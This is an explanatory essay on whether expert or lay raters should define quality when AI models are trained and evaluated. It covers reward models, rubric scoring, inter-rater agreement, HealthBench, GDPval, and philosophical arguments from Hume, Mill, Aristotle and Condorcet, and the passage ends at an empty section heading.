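# Experts or lay raters: whose judgment should define quality when AI is trained and tested

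## What raters do in AI development and how their disagreement is measured

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked two groups of readers to choose between short literary passages, one by a trained writer and one by a prompted AI model. Readers with a master's degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages for quality, while college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI passages.

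Human judgments steer the development of AI. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, but a good prediction isn't necessarily a helpful or truthful answer. To make the answers more helpful and truthful, developers pay people to read and judge them. Almost anyone can judge a recipe or a party invitation, but in medicine, law, translation or literature, experts and lay people often rate the same output very differently, and someone has to decide whose rating counts.

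Developers use ratings to train models, compare them and decide whether they are fit for release. In training, they adjust a model until it produces more of what raters approve of. To compare models' work with people's, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations and asked other members of the same occupation to choose between a model's work and a person's without knowing which was which. Comparisons alone cannot show whether a system is fit for release, because the better of two bad answers still wins. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built and tested a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Specialists in pedagogy, the developers themselves and an LLM judge (a language model that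 stands in for a human rater) all took part in the evaluation. The team had to decide what score was good enough and whom to believe when the scores differed.

### From choices to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic procedure for training on human preferences, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Next, raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields a pairwise preference, a judgment that one answer is better than another, for every pair of answers, so a ranking of four yields six preferences and a ranking of nine yields 36.

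The team used preferences from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. In the last step, InstructGPT wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT towards higher-scoring answers. This step needed no further human ratings, so the raters' preferences influenced it only through the reward model's scores.

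The link between choices and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score sA and answer B the score sB. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share p of raters chose A over B and the predicted probability of that choice is P, the average penalty for a poor prediction is −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P). Its slope with respect to the score difference is P − p, so the penalty is smallest when P equals p, and training moves the score difference towards ln(p / (1 − p)). If 85% of raters prefer A, A should end up 1.73 ahead, whoever the raters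 are.

A pairwise preference also doesn't show why the rater chose one output over the other. Developers who want reasons use a rubric, a written list of criteria that raters apply to an output one by one. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, recruited 182 professionals to write questions like those that come up in practice. For each question, the professional who wrote it listed 10 to 30 statements about the answer, each either true or false, with weights from −10 to 10. An essential point earns 8 to 10 points, and a severe error loses 8 to 10. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 6, 3 and −8, an answer that earns the 10 and the 3 but also makes the error gets 5 points out of a possible 19, or 0.26.

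A rubric score can replace the preference-trained reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used weighted checklists of 7 to 20 items as the reward for training on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote the checklists from reference answers, so any expert judgment came in through those answers. Whoever writes a rubric decides what counts, and a grader who applies it cannot give credit for a strength that is not on the list.

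### Experts, lay raters and target users

An expert rater has training and practice in the field of the work under review, such as a physician reading medical advice or a professional translator reading a translation. A lay rater lacks that training and may be a paid online worker or a member of the public. The target user is the person the output is for, and can be either expert or lay. A patient reading a discharge letter is a lay target user, and a surgeon reading an AI summary of the same case is an expert one. In PRBench, professionals wrote all the questions, but 26% of the finance questions and 47% of the legal ones represent users who are not experts. The instructors in the study by Szymanski and colleagues might be experts in chemistry but lay people in pedagogy.

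Many paid raters are neither experts nor target users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had to infer from the prompt alone what the customer wanted. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that the data behind a reward model should reflect the preferences of the intended audience, which can be extremely broad. It also reports that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality annotations still improve them. These two points favor different raters when the intended audience is non-expert.

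InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The screening test measured sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and ability to identify harmful text. It did not test professional knowledge, and OpenAI told raters to skip items that required expertise they lacked. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by just one rater each.

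Since then developers have added specialists. Workers told The Guardian that Google's contractor GlobalLogic began with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and built up to almost 2,000, while continuing to employ generalists, according to a passage reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the recruits of Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, firms that find skilled people for AI labs. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes the same trade a year later, and CBS News interviewed a Hollywood screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write creatively. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company's network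 has more than five million experts. Far fewer work on a given day; The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors each day.

### Agreement beyond chance

When two people rate the same items, the obvious statistic is how often they agree. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the professionals in GDPval 71%. Raw percentages flatter raters, though, because two people who pick between A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

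kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. By chance, they would both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

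The correction for chance is largest when both raters strongly favour the same answer. If each rater had chosen A in 80 of the 100 pairs, they would be expected to agree on 68 pairs by chance, and the same 70% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06.

Even specialists with a rubric fall well short of a kappa of 1. Two experts marking whether answers met the PRBench criteria reached an average kappa of 0.59. In the fiction study, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

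### Noise within a group and gaps between groups

Some disagreement is random, because raters lose attention or find two answers hard to choose between. Even one rater can judge the same pair differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots should use what they have stored about a user, participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer as before in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. More ratings average out random disagreement, but they only give a more precise measure of systematic disagreement, which is a difference between the average judgments of two groups.

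Kappa within a group is a poor guide to how that group's preferences differ from another's. If readers each pick the machine's passage 60% of the time, independently on every pair, any two of them agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. That is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet the group does prefer the machine's passages, and a few hundred ratings would be enough to detect that. The general readers in the fiction study were close to this case, since their agreement on individual pairs was near chance but they had a clear preference overall.

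A more telling test is whether people depart from a standard on the same items. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of band structures, which are diagrams of the energies that electrons can have in a crystal. A numerical score also gave a winner for each pair. Suppose two experts depart from the score at random, at rates e1 and e2. They then disagree only where exactly one of them departs, so their disagreement rate is e1(1 − e2) + e2(1 − e1), or 42% if both rates are 0.3. The actual disagreement was below the predicted rate for 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts, as one would expect if they tended to depart from the score on the same items. The 45 pairings reuse the same ten people, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems, and the paper's argument is based on the size of the shortfall after accounting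 for the difficulty of the comparisons. The same arithmetic would work with a lay majority in place of the score.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of expert and lay judgments of chatbot answers. It reanalyses MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons among six models, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha kept the 2,885 items on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners.

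That figure may not reflect a systematic gap, because two noisy raters can agree by luck. A rater who picks the better answer 80% of the time will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in the study of chatbot memory. If each pool had two such raters, the pools would choose opposite winners on about 11% of the items where both pools were unanimous, even if the pools did not differ.

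Jha's averages are more informative. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. The six models stayed in the same order, but Jha calculates a 0.86 probability that shifts of this size would reorder a ranking of ten models. Three LLM judges also agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The judges and the crowd may have similar preferences, or the experts' ratings may be noisier, since the two experts on an item disagreed half the time.

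Experts may not share a single standard either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's scores for business proposals with those of nine experts. Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. So wide a gap is hard to attribute to noise, and the researchers take it as a sign that professionals apply different standards.

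### Two groups in one pool

Suppose experts choose answer A over answer B 85% of the time, perhaps because B contains an error, while lay raters choose A only 40% of the time because B is easier to read. If experts supply 20% of the ratings, the share favouring A is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.49. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings learns to score the two answers almost equally, although experts clearly prefer A and lay raters moderately prefer B.

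| Expert share of ratings | Share choosing A | Score lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| 20% | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.625 | +0.51 |
| 100% | 0.85 | +1.73 |

Another ten thousand ratings from the same mix of raters would make the estimate of 0.49 more precise but would not change the result. If half the raters were experts, the pooled share would rise to 0.625, and training would push the model towards answers like A. The tipping point is an expert share of about 22%, so raising the share of experts by about two percentage points is enough to change which answer wins.

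Choosing the mix of raters is therefore a decision about quality. Jha calls it a hiring decision that researchers normally report in an appendix and never mention again. Often nobody makes it deliberately. The formula is based on the number of ratings, regardless of how many people produced them, and careful experts can be slow. In GDPval, a single comparison took over an hour on average. A developer might recruit equal numbers of experts and lay raters and expect the 0.625. But if lay raters complete four comparisons in the time an expert needs for one, only 20% of the ratings come from experts, and the reward model is back at 0.49.

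## The case for letting experts define quality

One simple rule for choosing raters is to hire only people who know the field. The classic defence of that rule comes from a debate about art. In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume looked for a way to settle disputes between people who like different things. He argued that nobody in practice treats all tastes as equally right. He was answering the view that a feeling can't be false in the way a belief about a fact can, because it only records how an object strikes someone, so "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right". Hume replied that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as mistaken as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

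Hume concluded that some people judge better than others, and he gave five marks of a good judge. Good sense helps the judge follow how the parts of a work serve its purpose, and delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Practice sharpens the judge's perception, comparison with other works provides a scale for judging, and freedom from prejudice keeps friendship, rivalry and fashion out of the verdict. Few people have all five marks, and Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do.

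Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to show that judges with delicate taste detect something real. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Each man missed what the other noticed, which is a reason to want a joint verdict. Hume added that their palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, though the bystanders would have been harder to convince.

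The key proves only that the wine had been in contact with leather and iron, not that the wine was otherwise good or that drinkers who couldn't taste the leather were any worse off.

John Stuart Mill based the authority of good judges on experience rather than perception. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he asked what makes one pleasure better than another, apart from quantity. He answered that the better pleasure is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these people disagree, the majority decides. People who know only one of the pleasures have no say, because they can't compare the two.

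The creative writing graduates in the fiction study fit Mill's description fairly well, because they have read both as general readers and as writers, which most general readers have not. But Mill's test assumes that training adds one kind of experience without taking another away. A physician can't easily go back to reading a discharge letter without knowing the vocabulary, and so may know only one side when judging whether the letter is clear.

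### Goods that buyers cannot judge

One argument for experts comes from economics and doesn't require ranking anyone's pleasures. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) describes credence goods, whose quality a buyer can't judge even after using them. One example is appendix removal, which is worthwhile only if the appendix was diseased. A patient who feels fine afterwards can't tell whether it was, whereas a diner knows by the end of a restaurant meal whether it tasted good.

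The more often customers approve of bad work, the less their approval tells us about quality. Suppose half of all repairs are good. If customers approve of 90% of the good repairs and 30% of the bad ones, an approved repair has a 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75% chance of being good. If they approve of 85% of the bad ones, the chance falls to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) = 51%, barely better than chance. More reviews would help if only quality affected approval. But if a reassuring manner raises approval by ten percentage points and doing the job properly raises it by only five, a thousand reviews will reliably favor a reassuring seller over a competent one.

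Much AI output is a credence good, meaning that the person who asked for it can't judge its quality even after using it. Someone who requests a translation into a language they don't read can't check it, and a flaw in a contract may stay hidden until a dispute arises years later. These users' approval mostly reflects what they can see, such as fluency and confidence.

But Darby and Karni's argument favours only experts with no stake in the sale. A surgeon who recommends a needless operation is an expert too, and the fraud is possible because the surgeon knows more than the patient. AI developers therefore need raters who have nothing to gain from one answer beating another.

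### Physicians' rubrics: HealthBench

More than 260 physicians help OpenAI define a good health answer, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI released an early product of this approach, a test called HealthBench, in 2025. It involved 262 physicians from 60 countries and contains 5,000 health conversations, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test. Medical schools and licensing boards had already done much of the work of selecting these experts, since they decide who counts as a physician.

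The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test for Chinese medicine. A language model, GPT-4.1, then checked answers against the criteria.

Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a woman who has diabetes, is afraid of needles and asks what she should know about starting insulin. The sample rubric awards 7 points for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for explaining why patients need insulin and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about the dose. It deducts 8 for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. An answer that earns all the points except those for addressing her fear, but is too technical, gets 7 + 5 + 4 − 2 = 14 points out of 22, or 0.64.

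Experts can write a patient's concerns into a standard. Across HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and 8% communication quality. A further 16% concern context, including whether the answer responds to cues about the user's situation.

Some clinical judgment is hard to put into criteria. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how 20 clinicians checked rubrics for an AI system built into electronic health records. The clinicians were confident (median 4 out of 5) that their rubrics captured what "correct" should mean. Yet one found that rubrics tended to be too generic for some situations, and another spoke of looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring scheme.

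Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgments, mostly from pairs of physicians who had marked the same case. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on 65% of cases by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

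Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in marks. Physicians also disagreed about as often when the medicine itself was uncertain as when it wasn't. Other physicians had sorted a subset of the cases by type of uncertainty, and the graders split on 13.4% of those with medical ambiguity, 13.2% of those with no uncertainty, and 28.0% of those with missing information or unclear wording. Fuller test cases might therefore bring physicians closer together, though not by much, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

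Physicians' own answers scored poorly on these rubrics. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians working without AI. Physicians with access to OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. In a newer comparison, OpenAI reports that a separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. These results don't disqualify physicians as judges, since people can judge answers well without being able to write better ones. But they suggest that the HealthBench rubrics describe something other than ordinary medical practice. For example, a busy doctor's short reply will lose points because completeness is the test's largest category.

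By November 2026, current models scored so close together on HealthBench that *InclusionMed* (2026), an audit of medical AI tests, excluded it after running eight models. The audit kept *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a successor for clinicians' own work introduced by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated the rubric for each task. OpenMFM's slides reviewing the test, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), report that 190 physicians contributed and that 525 of 15,079 candidate tasks remained. The new test deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so length alone is less of an advantage.

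Physicians still scored lower than the best system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. They scored 32.1 to its 64.1 on writing and documentation, and 42.7 to its 51.0 on advice on patients' care.

The shift towards professionals' tasks leaves a gap in testing. *InclusionMed* acknowledges that its current collection has no test intended mainly to assess help for patients and the public, although more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions.

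### Professionals' blind choices: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work, and its experts compare finished work instead of listing criteria in advance. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with at least four years in their occupation (14 on average) and a record of recognition or promotion. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Human reviewers checked each task an average of five times to make sure it was realistic.

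For the main results, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times. Three professionals compared each attempt with a human professional's work and explained their choices. They agreed 71% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.42 if they had picked each side equally often. That is not far from the HealthBench figure.

Hiding the source of each piece of work was a way to secure the freedom from prejudice that Hume required, but it worked imperfectly. Some work could still reveal its source, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The professionals considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results partly because of its formatting and slide layouts. Experts rated its work as good as or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. In Patwardhan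 and colleagues' updated results, the top model reached about 74%.

Because a preference doesn't show how bad the losing work was, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to re-grade GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. In about 29% of the ratings, they judged the work unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category that covers wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In another 23%, the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. A win rate counts all of these as the same loss, so it's a poor measure of safety even when every rater is an expert.

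A version called GDPval-AA, announced in late 2025, kept the tasks written by professionals but used a language model instead of professionals to choose the better submission. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis built it because paid experts are slow and costly, as systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains. *WorkFactory* (2026) prints instructions for the judge to compare two unlabelled submissions on correctness, completeness, usability and professional quality.

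How well a model can stand in for expert graders is unclear. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a small Gemini model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. The errors may also be systematic. Jha found that LLM judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, so a test that experts designed could drift towards lay preferences once a model grades it.

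### Who picks the judges?

Critics have long objected that Hume's standard is circular, because it defines good art as whatever good judges approve of and good judges as the people who approve of good art. Of his marks of a good judge, practice and comparison are the most open to this charge, because they improve a judge only if the judge studies the right works. Hume answered that whether a person has good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact. People can investigate it without first agreeing on what is beautiful. For example, one can test a taster's delicacy by pouring three glasses, two from the same bottle, and asking which is the odd one out.

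Using credentials to identify experts is still somewhat circular, because people in a field decide who qualifies as an expert in it. Doctors examine and license other doctors, and people in the same line of work promoted the experts GDPval recruited. Credentials also don't guarantee consistency. Robert Hodgson found that wine judges gave different scores to the same wine.

Expert judgment needs to be tested against facts that don't depend on the experts' opinion, and in medicine it often can be. If physicians say two drugs are dangerous together, researchers can check what happens to patients who take both, and the physicians lose authority if they turn out to be wrong. These checks are slow and don't exist for every question, but they give outsiders a reason to trust the profession on questions nobody has checked yet.

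Emptying the cask proved Hume's wine tasters right, but matters of taste have no such check. Hume relied instead on the test of time. Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London. But critics and schools help decide which books survive, so the test isn't independent of them. Critics' judgments can also fail the test. Hume thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby equal to Milton. Bunyan was then a favourite of ordinary readers, and *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since lasted better than Addison's essays.

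Hume accepted that even good judges would differ with temperament, age and country. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and none of these preferences is a mistake. Country matters in medicine too. *ClinConsensus* points out that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China, and bases its own rubrics on Chinese clinical practice. Anyone who uses only expert raters therefore still has to decide which experts to choose.

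### Why care what experts prefer?

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued that identifying the ideal critics is easier than explaining why their preferences should matter to an ordinary person who is happy with other works. Borrowing from Mill, he answered that the critics can appreciate both the works they prefer and the ones that person enjoys, so their preference is evidence that the person is missing something more rewarding.

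That is a good reason to try an unfamiliar book, but a weaker reason to train a model on the critics' preferences, because readers may need years of study to have the better experience. Someone who wants a story for a train journey gains little from merits they would notice only after a master's degree in creative writing. If developers trained only on the graduates' choices, general readers might get passages they enjoy less, and most of them will never learn to enjoy what the graduates enjoy.

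Levinson's question is much easier to answer for safety. A dangerous drug combination harms patients whether or not they can recognise it. They already want to avoid that harm, so they can benefit from a physician's knowledge without coming to share the physician's tastes.

Physicians' ratings reflect more than medical knowledge, though. HealthBench, as quoted by Borgohain and Mariathas, lists differences in risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagree. Medical training can teach a physician how likely a treatment is to cause severe nausea, but not how much nausea a patient should accept for a slightly better chance of recovery. A rubric that awards five points for recommending the treatment combines both judgments in one score.

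## The case for letting users define quality

Only the patient can decide how much nausea a better chance of recovery is worth. There are old arguments for giving users a say in much more than that. In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle asked whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. He first gave the objection that only physicians can judge a physician, and so on for every other art. One of his replies was that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

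The pilot in Aristotle's list is an expert, though not in carpentry. The pilot, the occupant and the guest all use the thing they are judging and know what they need it for. Aristotle limited the claim to arts whose products people can recognise without having mastered the art. Medicine fits badly because treatment is often a credence good, meaning that patients struggle to judge its quality even after receiving it.

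In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey answered people who wanted experts to govern in place of a public they considered ignorant. He wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where. He also thought that experts who formed a separate class would lose touch with the needs they were meant to serve, and so stop being wise. On this view, physicians who write rubrics for years without hearing from patients will gradually get worse at it, however good they were at the start.

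The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in *Distinction* (1979, English translation 1984), doubted that expert taste comes only from seeing more in a work. He cited surveys in which people's preferences in literature, painting and music closely followed their education and, to a lesser extent, their social origin. Because society ranks both the works and the people who enjoy them, what a person likes also marks their rank. "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier," he wrote. A critic who dismisses a popular novel may therefore be showing their own social rank as well as judging the book.

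Bourdieu held that a work of art has meaning only for someone who knows the code behind it, which is close to Hume's point about practice and comparison. But the experts' code may not be the one the work was made for. In Bourdieu's example, patrons in fifteenth-century Italy wanted value for money and prized paintings with expensive colours such as gold and ultramarine, while modern connoisseurs look at the same paintings quite differently.

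The social origin of a taste doesn't make it wrong, and general readers get their tastes from their upbringing too. Bourdieu's argument counts against treating creative writing graduates as neutral judges of fiction. It is much weaker in medicine, where a dangerous drug combination harms patients of every class.

### Needs, rights and numbers

People who want users to decide often run together three arguments, and each one supports a different panel of raters.

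One argument is that users know their own needs. A patient knows whether a letter answered the question that worried her, while a physician has to guess. This argument supports asking the people who will use the output, not lay people in general. A paid online worker who rates an answer to a stranger's medical question doesn't have the need that the answer is meant to meet. InstructGPT's raters were in that position.

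Another argument is that users have a right to decide what counts as quality even if they decide badly, just as a competent adult can refuse a treatment that every physician recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the philosopher David Estlund's version of this argument for decisions that bind a whole society. He accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people they ruled could rightfully object. His argument applies less clearly to a chatbot, because users can stop using it. One pool of ratings also shapes the answers all users get, and a right to decide for oneself doesn't cover what a model tells everyone else.

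The remaining argument is that many independent judgments average out error. It requires only that raters be right more often than wrong, even if they have no stake in the output or right to decide. A developer can use this argument to defend hiring a thousand crowdworkers to rate medical answers, but hiring them doesn't amount to consulting patients or respecting their rights.

### When a crowd beats an expert

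Aristotle compared the judgment of the many to a feast to which many people contribute. Some understand one part of a poem and some another, and together they understand the whole. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a different reason for trusting large groups. In his theorem people's mistakes cancel out, so they don't need to notice different things.

Condorcet's theorem has four conditions. Voters choose between two options, and exactly one option is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is greater than one half. Finally, the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells us nothing about the others. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

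P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches 1.

| Number of raters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If these conditions hold, the majority vote of about 40 lay raters who are each right 60% of the time is as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer is more reassuring, adding raters eventually makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

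Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they all read the same misleading text. Suppose they are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is better written. Their average accuracy is 60%. With 101 raters, the majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 75% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if their errors were independent. Adding more raters won't raise that figure, so an expert who is right 90% of the time is more accurate than a crowd of any size.

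Dietrich (2008) argued that Condorcet's assumptions of competence and independence are never justified together. For example, raters may be competent on average across all questions, but their errors are then correlated. Considering each kind of question separately removes the correlation, but the raters are not competent on the badly misleading kinds.

When raters differ in competence, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best rater alone. If two lay raters who are right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. For pure matters of taste, there may be no correct option, so the theorem doesn't apply. More votes then give a more precise measure of what people like, which may be what a developer wants to know.

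Dewey agreed with critics that majority rule on its own was foolish. He valued voting for the discussion beforehand, which brings people's needs to light. His reason has little to do with Condorcet's. But discussion also makes people's judgments more alike. Developers who collect ratings from people working alone keep those judgments independent but lose the discussion Dewey wanted.

### Accurate work that readers cannot use

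Experts can approve a document that its readers can't follow. The US National Institutes of Health recommends writing health materials at a 7th- to 8th-grade level, and about half of American adults read at the 8th-grade level. Yet most informed consent documents are written above a 10th-grade level, according to *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*. Patients need these documents to decide whether to consent, so a document they can't understand has failed, however accurate it is. *The Journey to Comprehensibility* describes a similar problem with court forms, which some researchers judged too complex to use without legal support. People who can't afford a lawyer still have to fill in these forms.

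Accessibility is easier to test than taste because researchers can check what readers understood instead of asking what they liked. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (2026), participants answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly after reading medical reports that ChatGPT had simplified, and 62% after reading the originals. The difference was largest for discharge summaries (89% against 62%). The difference for pathology reports (61% against 51%) could be due to chance.

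Suppose a report contains 20 points that a patient should know, and a simplified version leaves out two of them. Suppose also that patients learn about 12 points from the original and 15 from the simplified version. A physician who graded the two texts for completeness would prefer the original, although patients learn less from it. That preference would still be justified if one of the missing points was a warning to stop taking a drug before surgery.

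### Lawyers who prefer plain English

The example of the 20 points assumes that clear writing loses some content and therefore some expert approval. Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson tested lawyers' approval in a 2023 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They gave 105 American lawyers contract excerpts with the same meaning in traditional legal language and in plain English. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, the lawyers recalled about 45% of the traditional text and more than 50% of the plain text. In an earlier study by the same team, nonlawyers recalled about 38% of the traditional text and 45–50% of the plain text, so nonlawyers reading plain English did about as well as lawyers reading legal language. Much of the difficulty of the traditional text comes from long definitions in the middle of sentences.

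The team then asked more than 100 other lawyers to rate the documents. These lawyers judged the plain versions better overall and equally enforceable. They also thought clients would be more likely to agree to the plain versions, and were more willing to hire whoever wrote them.

For these contracts, developers wouldn't have to choose between pleasing experts and serving ordinary readers, because lawyers themselves prefer plainer language than they usually write. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes their usual style largely to templates, which save time and seem less risky than new wording. In later work, covered by MIT News in 2024, the same researchers suggested that the convoluted style also signals authority. How a developer collects expert judgment therefore matters, since a model that imitates existing contracts will learn traditional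 legal language, while lawyers who rate its drafts may push it towards plain English.

Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, thought the traditional excerpts used in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* were a caricature. One used "hereinbefore", which he found in 201 contracts in 60 days of US securities filings, while the ordinary "hereunder" appeared in more than 9,000. He also objected that the experiments' question about enforceability tested very little, since the two versions had the same meaning.

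Adams's most important point for the trade-off is that the excerpt left out stock phrases such as "time of the essence", which some lawyers believe have legal effects and might refuse to give up. The experiments are good evidence that lawyers don't value obscurity for its own sake, but they don't show whether lawyers would accept a clearer contract that they thought protected their client less.

### Better than nothing, or good enough?

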